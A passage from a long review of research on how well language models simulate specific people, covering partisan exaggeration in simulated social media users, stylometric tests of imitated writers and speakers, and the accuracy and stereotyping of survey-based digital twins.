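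*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) also counts indirectly against the explanation that learning to predict text causes the exaggeration. The researchers had nine open models reply as users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, and trained a classifier to tell these replies from human ones. Some were base models, which have learned only to predict text, and others had further training to follow instructions as a chatbot does. The base models' replies were harder for the classifier to tell from human ones. If learning to predict text caused the exaggeration, one would expect the opposite. But the researchers measured how detectable the replies were, not how partisan they were.

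Nudo and colleagues also studied only single replies about American politics, so they could not observe whether a simulation becomes more or less extreme during a conversation. Newer models have replaced all six they tested. Their January 2026 version, published in the journal *Online Social Networks and Media*, has the same conclusions for the same three model families.

### What in the persona causes it?

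*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* tests a different explanation, using models that include the newer GPT-5.4-mini. Its personas are built from real respondents' answers to a 2020 American election survey. Before placing the simulated respondents on an imitation of Twitter, the researchers asked them to rate both parties from 0 to 100. With the full persona, the gap between ratings of their own party and the other was 15 points wider than among the real respondents.

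The researchers then removed political statements from the persona in stages. They first removed the lists of all the people and groups that the respondent "loved" (rated at least 90) or "hated" (rated at most 10). This alone brought the gap down to the real level. Removing the respondent's party and past vote as well made the gap too small.

The proposed explanation is salience, or how prominent something is in a person's mind. A survey records an opinion on every question, including those the respondent rarely thinks about. The persona turns each answer into an instruction that applies all the time. For example, a respondent who gave the National Rifle Association a 5 when asked is simulated as hating it in every conversation.

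No single edit to the persona fixed every problem. With the full persona, all the simulated Democrats called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and all the simulated Republicans said the same of Democrats. Deleting the lists of loves and hates did not change this, but deleting the statement of party did. The researchers also tried adding a preference unrelated to politics, telling half the simulated users that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it, but the political divisions remained as wide as before.

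These personas consist of survey statements, not past tweets, so the experiment does not directly explain Nudo and colleagues' results. But thirty election tweets might have the same effect as the lists of loves and hates if the model treats each tweet as an instruction to talk about the election again.

### Do past posts bring the reply closer to the real one?

Nudo and colleagues compare simulations with users mainly on totals and averages. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) measured how close each simulated reply came to what the user wrote. They held out the latest reply from each of 650 English-speaking X users, had small open models predict it, and calculated the distance between the embeddings of the two texts, where a lower number means a closer meaning.

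For Llama 3.1 8B, the average distance was 0.615 with no information about the user, 0.513 with a short biography and 0.428 with up to 29 past exchanges. Much of the gain came from learning what a reply on X looks like. Without examples, the model wrote more than four times as much as the real users. After Schwager and colleagues fine-tuned it on other people's replies, adding the user's history reduced the distance only slightly, from 0.418 with no information about the user to 0.399.

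A small distance doesn't rule out exaggeration either. One user answered a tweet about record global heat with just "LOL". The model, replying as that user, wrote "By a landslide in the land of make believe". It had expanded the user's reply into a full joke about climate change, but the distance was 0.26, much better than average.

Pagan and colleagues found that past posts help models match a user's style but not their meaning. Replies became harder to tell from human ones when the prompt contained ten of the user's own replies, and harder still when it included related earlier posts. Hashtags and emojis then became less useful for spotting model replies on X, which fits the drop in hashtags in four of Nudo and colleagues' six models. But the typical similarity in meaning to the real replies fell slightly, from 0.18 to 0.16 on X and from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit, on a scale where 1 is identical.

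That seems to contradict Schwager and colleagues, but the two studies have different baselines. Pagan and colleagues' starting prompt already asked for a single sentence and described the user based on 100 past replies, so they could not get the large early gain from learning the format.

Pagan and colleagues also had each model write 20 versions of every reply. They used one method to pick the version closest to the real reply and another to pick the version that a second classifier rated most human. The two methods chose the same version 5 to 10 per cent of the time, close to the 5 per cent expected by chance.

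### Too cheerful, too even, or too hostile

Simulated social media users can instead sound too positive. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 8B three of a user's past exchanges and asked it to answer a fourth tweet in keeping with them. Its replies contained more positive emotion than the real ones. Fine-tuning it on other users' replies made its writing more like that of people on most measures. A simulation may therefore make an angry user too friendly or too hostile, depending on the model and how much of the user's writing it sees.

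In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (Composta, Fontana and colleagues, 2025), 100 simulated users modelled on Twitter accounts from the 2022 Italian election interacted for 21 simulated days. They ran on versions of Llama without the usual safety filters, but their posts still varied less in tone and toxicity than real ones. Each user had a coalition label, a short summary of its principles and a typical level of toxicity, but no past tweets to imitate.

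Hostility can be too high in one part of a simulation and too low in another. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compares a simulated forum with Voat, a defunct site similar to Reddit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated posts that opened discussions had an average toxicity of 0.116, against 0.031 on Voat. The simulated comments beneath them averaged 0.161, lower than Voat's figure of about 0.2. Giving the simulated users neutral personas cut average toxicity by 47 per cent, so the original personas accounted for much of the toxicity.

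Results depend so much on the setting that a simulation that passes a test on one platform may fail on another. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) imitated X users in English and German. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, they argue that researchers should check a simulation against real behaviour in the same setting they fitted it to.

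## Do models overuse the phrases of the writers and speakers they imitate?

Hashtags and emojis are only a small part of how people write. Ruth Hallam has a slogan, but she also has less noticeable habits, such as short sentences and a willingness to revisit a decision in a year. A model could overuse the slogan, miss the habits, or do both in the same reply. Researchers in stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, have several ways to check an imitation, though they developed most of these methods to identify authors, not to detect exaggeration.

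### How researchers test an imitation

In authorship attribution, a program trained on several people's writing predicts which of them wrote a new text. In authorship verification, a program predicts whether the same person wrote two texts. An imitation passes either test if the program attributes it to the person being imitated.

Other tests count function words, such as "the", "of" and "we". People use these constantly and without much thought, so the counts can reveal an author even when the subject changes. Savoy (2025), in *How effective is OpenAI to write speeches for the US president?*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o write State of the Union addresses for six presidents, from Reagan to Biden. The prompt included the president's real address for that year. "We", "us", "our" and "ourselves" made up 4.2 per cent of the words in the real addresses and 8.3 per cent in GPT-4o's. The word "she" never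 appeared in the imitations.

Savoy also measured the distance between whole vocabularies. The method scales the word counts of the longer text down to the length of the shorter one, adds up the absolute differences for every word, and divides by twice the shorter text's length. The distance ranges from 0, when two texts use every word equally often, to 1, when they have no words in common. The real presidents formed one cluster, GPT-3.5's imitations a second and GPT-4o's a third. GPT-4o's imitation of Reagan was therefore closer to its imitation of Biden than to the real Reagan. Within GPT-4o's cluster, the Republicans and the Democrats formed separate groups, so its imitations reflected some differences between the parties.

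The classifier accuracies and distances in these tests show that an imitation differs from the person's real language, but not whether it caricatures the person's style or shows too little of it. A simulated Hallam who uses her slogan in every sentence would fail these tests, and so would one who sounds like a press release.

### What the type-token ratio measures

Vocabulary diversity seems more relevant to the question, because a model that keeps repeating someone's favorite phrases will use fewer different words. The simplest measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). "This town belongs to the people who live in it" has ten words, all different, so its ratio is 1. If Hallam says it twice, there are ten types but twenty tokens, so the ratio is 0.5.

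The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur and new ones appear less often, so it is only safe to compare texts of similar length. The ratio also doesn't show which words or phrases the writer repeats. If one simulated Hallam ends every answer with her slogan and another ends every answer with a phrase of the model's own, "We must put our community first", their ratios will be about the same, although only the first overuses Hallam's phrase.

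Savoy's word counts can also mislead. GPT-4o's addresses for Trump contain 1,027 different words out of 25,049, a ratio of 0.04, while Trump's own contain 3,200 out of 22,189, a ratio of 0.14. But GPT-4o's speeches were short, so Savoy had it write each one ten times. Ten drafts of the same speech will repeat many of the same words whoever writes them, which lowers the ratio.

### Trump, Obama, Whitman and Wordsworth

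Alsadhan (2026), in *Decoding AI Authorship*, compared the writing of four famous men with imitations by three models. Each model wrote 3,000 tweets as Donald Trump, 3,000 as Barack Obama, 300 poems as Walt Whitman and 300 as William Wordsworth. The prompts gave only the name and a topic, so the models had to rely on what they had learned about each man in training. The table gives the type-token ratios.

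| Target | Real texts | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump (tweets) | 0.090 | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.028 |
| Obama (tweets) | 0.092 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Whitman (poems) | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| Wordsworth (poems) | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.052 |

Trump's tweets contain about 5,060 different words, while Gemini's 3,000 imitations contain roughly 630. The real and simulated collections are similar in length, so length does not explain the gap.

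However, the choice of topics probably explains much of the difference in vocabulary. Alsadhan restricted the simulated tweets to economics and healthcare, while the real ones covered whatever Trump and Obama tweeted about. Each subject has its own names and vocabulary, so even a perfect imitator would use fewer different words on two topics than Trump used on all of his. The models were also answering much the same request thousands of times. A fairer test would compare the imitations with Trump's real tweets on those two topics, but Alsadhan does not report one.

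The poems are a better guide, because Alsadhan took the topics for the imitations from keywords for the original poems. The gap between the imitations and the originals is much smaller here. GPT-4o's imitation of Whitman is nearly as varied as Whitman, although Claude's ratio is less than half the real one. Models seem to repeat themselves more than the people they imitate, but the eightfold difference between Trump and Gemini's imitation of him is not a reliable measure of how much more. It also doesn't show that Gemini was repeating Trump's phrases rather than its own.

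Alsadhan's tone scores provide more evidence about exaggeration. They come from LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories, and higher scores are more positive, up to 100. The median for Trump's real tweets was 20, compared with 76 for GPT-4o's imitations, 34 for Claude's and 3 for Gemini's. Obama's real median was also 20, and the three models' imitations of him had medians between 78 and 97. The two real medians are identical to the second decimal place, which suggests that this is the score LIWC gives a tweet with no emotional words. If so, the typical real tweet from either man had no emotional words, and the models usually added some. GPT-4o made Trump cheerful and Gemini made him angry, but only Gemini's version looks like a caricature. The restricted topics could have affected these scores too.

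Whether a model exaggerates or understates a trait can depend more on the model than on the person it imitates. On LIWC's scale for confident, high-status language, Trump's own language scored 63 and Obama's scored 80. GPT-4o's imitations scored higher, at 84 and 95, while Claude's scored lower, at 51 and 64.

A reader who saw only one imitation might not notice any of this. Alsadhan also measured perplexity, which is how hard it is for another language model to predict each next word. Claude's Wordsworth poems were as unpredictable as Wordsworth's own, with a median of 111 for both, even though Claude had the lowest ratio of the three models for Wordsworth. The repetition was mostly across poems rather than within them. A classifier trained on many examples could still tell real texts from imitations 90 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the author and model.

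All three models date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them.

### Writers the model has never heard of

Ordinary people have no public image for a model to exaggerate. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested imitations of 400 everyday writers of news articles, emails, Reddit posts and blogs. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text that person had written, then asked the models to write that text in the person's style.

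A verification program classified 95 to 97 per cent of the news imitations as being by the same author as the original, as well as about 96 per cent of the emails, 50 to 66 per cent of the Reddit imitations and 17 to 21 per cent of the blogs. The high scores for news and emails were probably due in part to content, which the summary had supplied. When four of the models received only the summary and no writing samples, the program still accepted 93 to 94 per cent of their news articles and about 85 per cent of their emails.

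Giving the models ten samples instead of two hardly improved the results. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitations worse. An attribution program included the right author among its top five guesses for 69 per cent of the simulated emails when the samples were random, but only 36 per cent when they matched the topic. Wang, Tripto and colleagues suggest that samples on a single topic show too little of an author's range. This is a problem for personas built by searching for a person's most closely related past remarks, as *InterviewSim* does. For example, Hallam's comments on libraries may be the best source for her views on the subject but a poor sample of how she talks.

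Wang, Tripto and colleagues conclude that the models fall back on a generic tone. Results from an AI detector support this, since it classified fewer than 1 per cent of GPT-4o's imitations as human writing, except among the emails. But the detector may be especially good at spotting text from OpenAI's models, and it more often misclassified imitations by Google's models as human.

### Copying instead of imitating

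Newer models still have this problem. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models that were current in January 2026. They picked 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles, gave each model three reviews by each reviewer, and asked for a new one about a different kind of product. One prompt only asked the model to learn the style. A longer one listed aspects of style to imitate and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases.

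To judge the results, Gupta and Ishihara used embeddings designed to represent style, and set the threshold that best separated pairs of reviews by the same person from pairs by different people. They also counted the sentences that each model copied word for word from the samples.

| Model | Passed as the reviewer (%) | Copied sentences, simple prompt | Copied sentences, copying forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
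| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5 | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5 | 38 | 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0 | 34 | 47 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0 | 13 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The one model that often passed did so largely by copying. It also reused sentences with small changes. One imitation turned "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" into "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". To measure this reuse, Gupta and Ishihara divided the number of three-word sequences that two sentences share by the number of different sequences in the pair. This pair scores 5 out of 10, or 0.5. They found the highest-scoring pair for each author and averaged the scores. The average was 0.33 between a reviewer's own reviews, and above 0.9 between the reviews and Gemini's imitations.

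People repeat themselves, so a good imitation reuses some of their phrases. Gupta and Ishihara compared three of each reviewer's reviews with the other three and found 58 identical sentences. They conclude that every model except Gemini reuses an author's phrases less than the author does. But for the models, they compared only two simulated reviews per prompt with the three sample reviews each was based on. Scaling the human count from three reviews to two gives about 39, which is roughly level with DeepSeek's counts and with Grok's count for the simple prompt. The conclusion clearly holds only for Claude and the two GPT models.

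Gemini's total is nearly twenty times the scaled human figure, which is the clearest evidence here of overused phrases. Some of the sentences Gemini copied, such as "I would buy this again", could well be a reviewer's habitual phrases, but others were passing remarks about one product, which the reviewer may never have made again. A model that copies both kinds is overusing the samples whether or not they contain anything typical of the person, so this isn't quite caricature.

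Gupta and Ishihara found no reliable link between how distinctive a reviewer was and how close the imitations came. If models worked mainly by seizing on whatever sets a writer apart, one might expect unusual writers to be easier to imitate. For five of the six models, the easier reviewers were those whose own samples were most alike, partly because any text is further on average from samples that are spread out. The test measures only distance, so an exaggerated imitation of a distinctive writer would count as a failure, which could hide a link between distinctiveness and ease of imitation.

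### Telling the model what is distinctive

A user can describe a person's style to a model in words instead of showing it samples. Siskou and Hautli-Janisz (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Prompting LLMs with Speaker-Specific Rhetorical Fingerprints*, tried this with four commissioners who preside over parole hearings in California. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 read the transcript of a hearing and then delivered the decision as the commissioner. In one version of the prompt, the models had to pick up the commissioner's style from the transcript. The other version also described how heavily the commissioner used each of ten features, such as legal jargon, modal verbs and the word "I".

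Siskou and Hautli-Janisz report each feature in standard deviations above or below the average of the four real commissioners. Commissioner 3 says "I" more than the others and Commissioner 4 says it less. The table shows the results when GPT-4o imitated them.

| Use of "I" and "my" | Commissioner 3 | Commissioner 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real statements | 1.08 | −1.21 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o without the description | −1.50 | −1.47 | 0.03 |
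| GPT-4o with the description | 2.69 | −1.90 | 4.59 |

Without the description, GPT-4o did not distinguish between the two commissioners. With it, the difference between them was twice the real one, and each simulated commissioner was further from the average than the real person, which is exaggeration in Perkins's sense. GPT-4.1 did much the same. Writing a persona by listing what is distinctive about a person may unintentionally produce this result.

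Most features did not respond this way. Commissioner 4 says "we" more than the others, and the prompt asked for it, but all three models used "we" less than any real commissioner. They also used too few linking words such as "because" and "however", even when imitating the commissioner who favours them. Siskou and Hautli-Janisz conclude that each model has its own style, which dominates the speaker's.

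GPT-4o's use of "we" complicates that conclusion. The model used the word about twice as often as real presidents but less often than real parole commissioners, so it does not overuse the word in every role. Savoy notes that leaders in power typically use "we" heavily. GPT-4o seems to have exaggerated how presidents in general talk, which makes the addresses closer to a caricature of the office than of Reagan or Biden. For the parole hearings, Siskou and Hautli-Janisz suspect that the models did not account for the fact that a presiding commissioner speaks for a panel.

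In the parole study, the simulated commissioners used a far wider range of words than the real ones. Siskou and Hautli-Janisz measured this with MTLD, the average number of words a text runs before its type-token ratio drops below a set level, which depends much less on text length than the ratio itself. Every imitation was at least 5 standard deviations above the real average, and some were 40 above. The gaps are this large partly because the four commissioners differ so little from one another, but the direction is clear. This finding and Alsadhan's seem to conflict but are compatible, because MTLD measures variety within one statement, while Alsadhan's ratio covers thousands of tweets together. A model can avoid repeating itself within a text and still write much the same text every time. The real commissioners were also speaking aloud to inmates who needed to understand them, and people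 repeat words more when they speak plainly.

### Slogans and small words

None of these studies counts how often a named person's signature phrases appear in real and simulated text, and such counts seem to be rare. For Hallam, a researcher would need to find the phrases she uses more than other councillors do, then count them in speeches the model had not seen and in simulated speeches on the same topics. The real and simulated text would also have to come from the same kind of occasion, since Hallam ends most speeches with her slogan but didn't use it when a reporter asked about the library.

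Until someone does this, the evidence that models overuse catchphrases is only indirect. When a model imitates a famous person, it can exaggerate their public image, as Gemini may have done with its angry Trump. If the person is unknown and the prompt gives only a name, the model has no public image to exaggerate. The model's own voice can still affect imitations of famous people, since the simulated presidents resembled one another even when the prompt included the real address.

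Writing samples can lead a model to copy, as with Gemini 3 Pro, but more often the imitation remains recognisably the model's. In Nudo and colleagues' study, however, X users' past tweets made their simulations more partisan. This may be because party allegiance is conspicuous. A model can identify it from thirty tweets and state it in every reply, just as GPT-4o could follow an instruction to say "I" more often. Sentence rhythm and linking words are harder to identify and to adjust on purpose. This explanation is still a guess, because no study has varied fame, samples and type of feature separately.

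If this is right, a single reply can be both a caricature and generic, with Hallam's slogan among sentences that no councillor would say. Classifiers would detect such a reply easily because they count the small words, but people might miss it because they listen for the slogan. Siskou and Hautli-Janisz cite a 2024 experiment in which people judged simulated answers from politicians more authentic than the politicians' real answers.

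## Does knowing more about a person remove the stereotype?

A model may rely on stereotypes because the persona contains little other information. If so, giving the model more information about the person should reduce the stereotyping. Giving models X users' past tweets made the simulations of those users more partisan, but the models saw only thirty tweets about one election. Builders of digital twins can supply hundreds of answers about someone's personality, finances and beliefs.

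Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested such twins in 19 studies at Columbia University. They preregistered the studies, publishing their plans and measures before collecting data. The 164 outcomes included how fair people find hotel resort fees, whether they would apply for a job if an algorithm screened applicants, and which news stories they would share. The 1,784 participants had already answered more than 500 questions for an earlier project. For each participant, the researchers put these answers in a prompt of about 128,000 characters and had GPT-4.1 answer the new questions as that person.

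### What 500 answers added

Peng and colleagues compared the twins with simulations based on only 14 demographic facts about the person, such as age, income and political party. They also compared them with an empty persona, which contained no information about the person, and with randomly chosen answers.

They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the real and simulated answers, as a share of the scale's length. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between real and simulated answers across participants. It is high when people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same, and 0 when there is no relationship.

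| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full persona | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. A model given no information about the person achieved nearly nine tenths of that improvement. The difference in accuracy between the full persona and demographics alone was small enough to be due to chance.

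The full persona improved the correlation, but 0.197 is still weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. The empty persona's correlation is above zero only because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers changed with the version.

Correlation can rise without accuracy improving, as Peng and colleagues explain with an example of two people who have similar demographics. Asked to rate their lack of control from 1 to 7, one answers 2 and the other 4. Given only their demographics, the model might answer 3 for both, which is one point off each time. Given their full personas, it might answer 3 and 5, which is still one point off each time but puts the two people in the right order. On the actual question, the full persona raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

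A campaign deciding which voters to visit first may need only a ranking of them, but a council that wants to know how Ruth Hallam will vote needs a prediction of her actual vote.

### Stereotype or default answer?

The first systematic distortion Peng and colleagues found was insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins differed too little from one another and from the model's default. The twins' answers varied less than the participants' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. When asked about their father's education, almost all the twins said he had only completed high school. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were closer to the empty persona's (0.175 away on average) than to those of the people they were simulating (0.252 away).

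The second distortion is stereotyping. The twins were only 0.132 away from the demographics-only simulations, much closer than they were to the people they simulated. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins relied heavily on demographics and made little use of the other answers.

The distances don't prove this, because the model might answer close to the middle of the scale whatever the persona, while real people's answers are spread across it. Its simulations would then be close to one another and far from the people, even if it applied no stereotype. Part of the 0.252 also comes from people's inconsistency, which no simulation could match.

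The twins were closer to the demographics-only simulations than to the empty persona, which is better evidence that demographics affected their answers. But some similarity is inevitable, because the full persona begins with the same 14 demographic questions and answers. Using demographics isn't necessarily a mistake either, since groups do differ. Comparing each twin with the demographics-only simulation of a different person would help. If the twin were just as close to that simulation, the similarity would come from the model's default rather than the person's demographics.

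A reanalysis of the same data in *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) suggests that the default matters a great deal. Ahn, Mao and Lee subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the real and the simulated answers, leaving only how people differ from the average. The empty persona explained 0.10 per cent of the variance in these differences, demographics 2.19 per cent and the full persona 4.44 per cent. The full persona therefore explained about twice as much as demographics did, which is evidence against the idea that the twins only repeated a demographic stereotype. But it still left more than 95 per cent of the variance unexplained.

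The twins were even slightly less accurate than a method that ignores the individual. Ahn and colleagues predicted each person's answer by averaging the other participants' answers to the same question. This method scored 76.9 out of 100, and the twins scored 75.8. It only works for questions that other people have already answered, but it shows that a high accuracy score doesn't require knowing anything about the person.

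The clearest sign of stereotyping is in one of the 19 studies, on hidden fees. Participants rated their support for government regulation of pricing from 1 to 7. With each step on a five-step scale from very liberal to very conservative, people's support fell by 0.44 points and their twins' by about 0.97. This is exaggeration in Perkins's sense, applied to a difference between groups, even though the model had hundreds of other answers from each person.

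In the same study, the twins' ratings of the fairness of the fees also varied only half as much as the participants' ratings, although the averages were almost identical (3.27 for the twins and 3.28 for the participants). A twin can apparently stay close to the default on one question and follow a political stereotype on another.

Politics did not always have this effect. When the twins chose news stories to share, they gave far more weight to a story's political lean than the participants did. But the participants disapproved of people who donate to both parties, while the twins were more lenient and sometimes even favourable. The mega-study's twins therefore seem mostly to stay too close to the model's default, with exaggeration on some political questions.

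Peng and colleagues describe three more distortions:

- **Representation bias:** the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- **Ideological bias:** they were more trusting of other people and of technology than the participants were.
- **Hyper-rationality:** they knew too much and reasoned too well. Twins picked the correct definition of a fee 99.9 per cent of the time, and people 52 per cent.

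### How consistent are people with themselves?

People don't always answer a question the same way twice, so even a very good twin will sometimes be wrong. Researchers measure this inconsistency by asking the same people the same questions again later, and they call the result test-retest accuracy.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) collected the answers that the mega-study later used. Over four rounds of surveys, 2,058 Americans answered questions for an average of almost two and a half hours in total. The last round repeated 88 of the questions, and people's second answers matched their first with an accuracy of 81.7 per cent. Twins that had seen neither set of answers scored 71.7 per cent, or about 88 per cent of the participants' own accuracy.

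That ratio overstates how well the twins did, because random guessing already scored 59.2 per cent. The twins closed only 56 per cent of the gap between guessing and people's own consistency. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the test and found that giving everyone the average answer reached 92.6 per cent of test-retest accuracy, compared with 89.0 per cent for the twins. This helps explain why *Twin-2K-500* had encouraging results and the mega-study had disappointing ones, although both used the same people and the same kind of twin. *Twin-2K-500* emphasised accuracy, while the mega-study also tested whether the twins' answers reflected the differences between people.

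A simulation can exceed a person's test-retest accuracy, which researchers often treat as a ceiling. Suppose Hallam would say yes to closing the library on Mondays 80 per cent of the time, depending on her mood. Two of her answers will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A simulation that always says yes will match her 80 per cent of the time, because only her answers vary.

How consistently people repeat their answers limits how well a model can predict the differences between them. Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61 per cent of the variance in how people differed from the average was stable between the two surveys, typically about four weeks apart. The rest was unpredictable noise. The *Twin-2K-500* twins explained 5.3 per cent of the variance, about 9 per cent of what was possible, so people's inconsistency is not the main reason for the twins' errors.

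Most of the stable differences between people were specific to particular questions. A general tendency to give higher or lower answers accounted for only 6 of the 61 percentage points. The other 55 came from differences such as one person loving jazz and disliking cilantro more than most people do. Hallam's support for the mobile library is a difference of this kind. The twins recovered about a tenth of these question-specific differences, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent.

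### Two-hour interviews

A better-known study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), reports more favourable results. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on topics from their life stories to their views on current issues. The participants also completed the General Social Survey and a personality test, and took part in several experiments. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

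The table shows how often the simulations picked the participant's exact answer on 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

| Source of the answers | Exact matches (%) |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3 |
| Short self-written description | 59.7 |
| Demographics | 60.4 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3 |
| Interview | 69.4 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8 |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5 |

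Unlike the mega-study's twins, the simulations with interviews and survey answers clearly beat both demographics and a method that ignores the individual.

Park and colleagues also repeated two of Peng and colleagues' tests. Simulations that had only demographics agreed with the model's default answer 75 per cent of the time and with the real person 61 per cent of the time. With interviews and survey answers, the figures were 64 and 73 per cent, so these simulations were closer to the person than to the default. They also agreed with the person 3.6 percentage points more often than with a demographic simulation. This is stronger evidence than it looks, because two simulations from the same model share its default answers and are therefore likely to agree with each other.

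Simulations based on the short self-written description failed the second test, leaning towards the demographic simulation by 15.6 points. But they had far less information than the mega-study's twins, so this result doesn't show how twins with 500 answers would do on the newer model.

Adding interviews and survey answers reduced political stereotyping but did not remove it. Park and colleagues measured how strongly attitudes were correlated with ideology. The average correlation was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in the simulations with the added information, which removed about 60 per cent of the excess. Some of the remaining excess may not be exaggeration, since random variation in people's answers weakens the correlations among real participants. The spread of simulated answers also rose from 70 to 87 per cent of the real spread.

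Across eight measures of distortion, the interviews and survey answers typically closed about half the gap between the demographic simulations and the participants. They did not reduce hyper-rationality. In economic games with real money, the simulations were no more accurate than predicting the average choice for everyone, however much information the model had about the person.

### Relevant information or more information?

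The mega-study's twins had plenty of information, but much of it had little to do with the new questions. A personality test is a poor guide to whether someone would value a digital certificate of ownership for a luxury sweater, the subject of one of the studies. Peng and colleagues also trained a separate conventional statistical model for each outcome, using the same personas and up to 650 participants' real answers. The correlation still stayed below 0.29, so a better language model might not have predicted much better from these personas.

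Park and colleagues' simulations had more relevant material. Some of their survey answers came from the same survey the researchers used for the test, although the researchers withheld the test questions and any others that overlapped too much with them. The interviews contained the answer to about one test question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. The amount of material mattered less. When the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

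Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern within *Twin-2K-500*. On ten questions about participants' support for policies, the twins recovered question-specific differences amounting to 13.4 per cent of the variance between people. On 29 other questions, the figure was 0.4 per cent, although people's answers to those questions were nearly as stable. The personas included party and ideology, which help predict views on policy. A few remarks about rural services would probably predict Hallam's view of the mobile library better than a complete personality profile would.

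### Why the correlations aren't comparable

Park and colleagues' interview study reports a correlation of 0.86 for personality traits, and Peng and colleagues' mega-study reports 0.197, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Peng and colleagues point out that the interview study calculates correlations across questions for each person, while the mega-study calculates them across people for each question. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) calls the first a participant-profile correlation and the second an item-level correlation.

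An invented example shows how large the difference is. Hallam answers three questions with 3, 4 and 7, and another councillor answers them with 1, 4 and 5. A model gives the average answers, 2, 4 and 6, for both of them. Across the three questions, its answers have a correlation of 0.96 with each councillor's. But because its answers are the same for both, they can't be used to tell which councillor is more in favour of anything. Peng and colleagues' method would give a correlation of 0.

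The same thing happens in Park and colleagues' results. Their demographic simulations had a correlation of 0.73 for personality, but their average error was no smaller than you would get by giving everyone the average score on each trait.

### Twins from an existing survey

Kinzinger and Hartmann used the same kind of correlation as the mega-study and got much higher figures. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey not designed for this purpose. Each twin had up to 766 of the person's answers and predicted their answers to 183 other questions. They tested three open models, Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, with different amounts of information and types of prompt.

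The best accuracy was 0.788 and the best correlation was 0.590, three times the mega-study's average. Giving the model all the available answers instead of demographics raised accuracy by an average of 5 percentage points and correlation by 0.22. Most of the gain in accuracy was on questions where the model did badly without a persona.

The test was easier in one important respect, because Kinzinger and Hartmann chose the 183 questions at random from the same survey as the persona, while the mega-study ran entirely new studies. Many of the German questions are about work, housing or migration, so a person's other answers may narrow down the missing one. Somebody who reports having no job, for example, probably doesn't report a long commute. Kinzinger and Hartmann's own explanation is that the German survey captures more of what distinguishes people than the personality and cognitive tests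 in *Twin-2K-500* do, and both explanations may be right. These results are more encouraging for a firm that wants to fill gaps in its customer records than for one that wants reactions to a new product.

The twins' answers also varied about as much as people's. The average ratio of simulated to real spread was 0.99 for Qwen 3, 1.07 for Ministral 3 and 0.88 for Gemma 4. But across the models and prompts the ratio was already 0.98 when the twins had only demographics, so the extra information did not produce the realistic spread. A realistic overall spread also does not rule out stereotyping, as the example of the residents and shopkeepers showed. Kinzinger and Hartmann did not measure spread within and between groups separately.

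The form of the persona did matter. Some twins received the person's original questions and answers, and others received a written summary. One person had chosen the lowest of six options, "does not apply at all", for a statement about getting annoyed when others take their attention away. The summary said only that she does not get annoyed, which leaves out how strongly she rejected the statement. Using the original answers instead of a summary raised accuracy by 6 to 7 percentage points for Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, but hardly at all for Qwen 3. It made little difference to the correlation for any of the three models.

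### Newer models and fine-tuning

Newer models have not reliably made better twins. Peng and colleagues repeated the mega-study with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, and none did significantly better than GPT-4.1. In Ahn and colleagues' reanalysis, the newer models explained 2.2 to 3.4 per cent of the differences between people, less than GPT-4.1's best result of 4.4 per cent. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their writing. Many models' predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default. The much older GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one.

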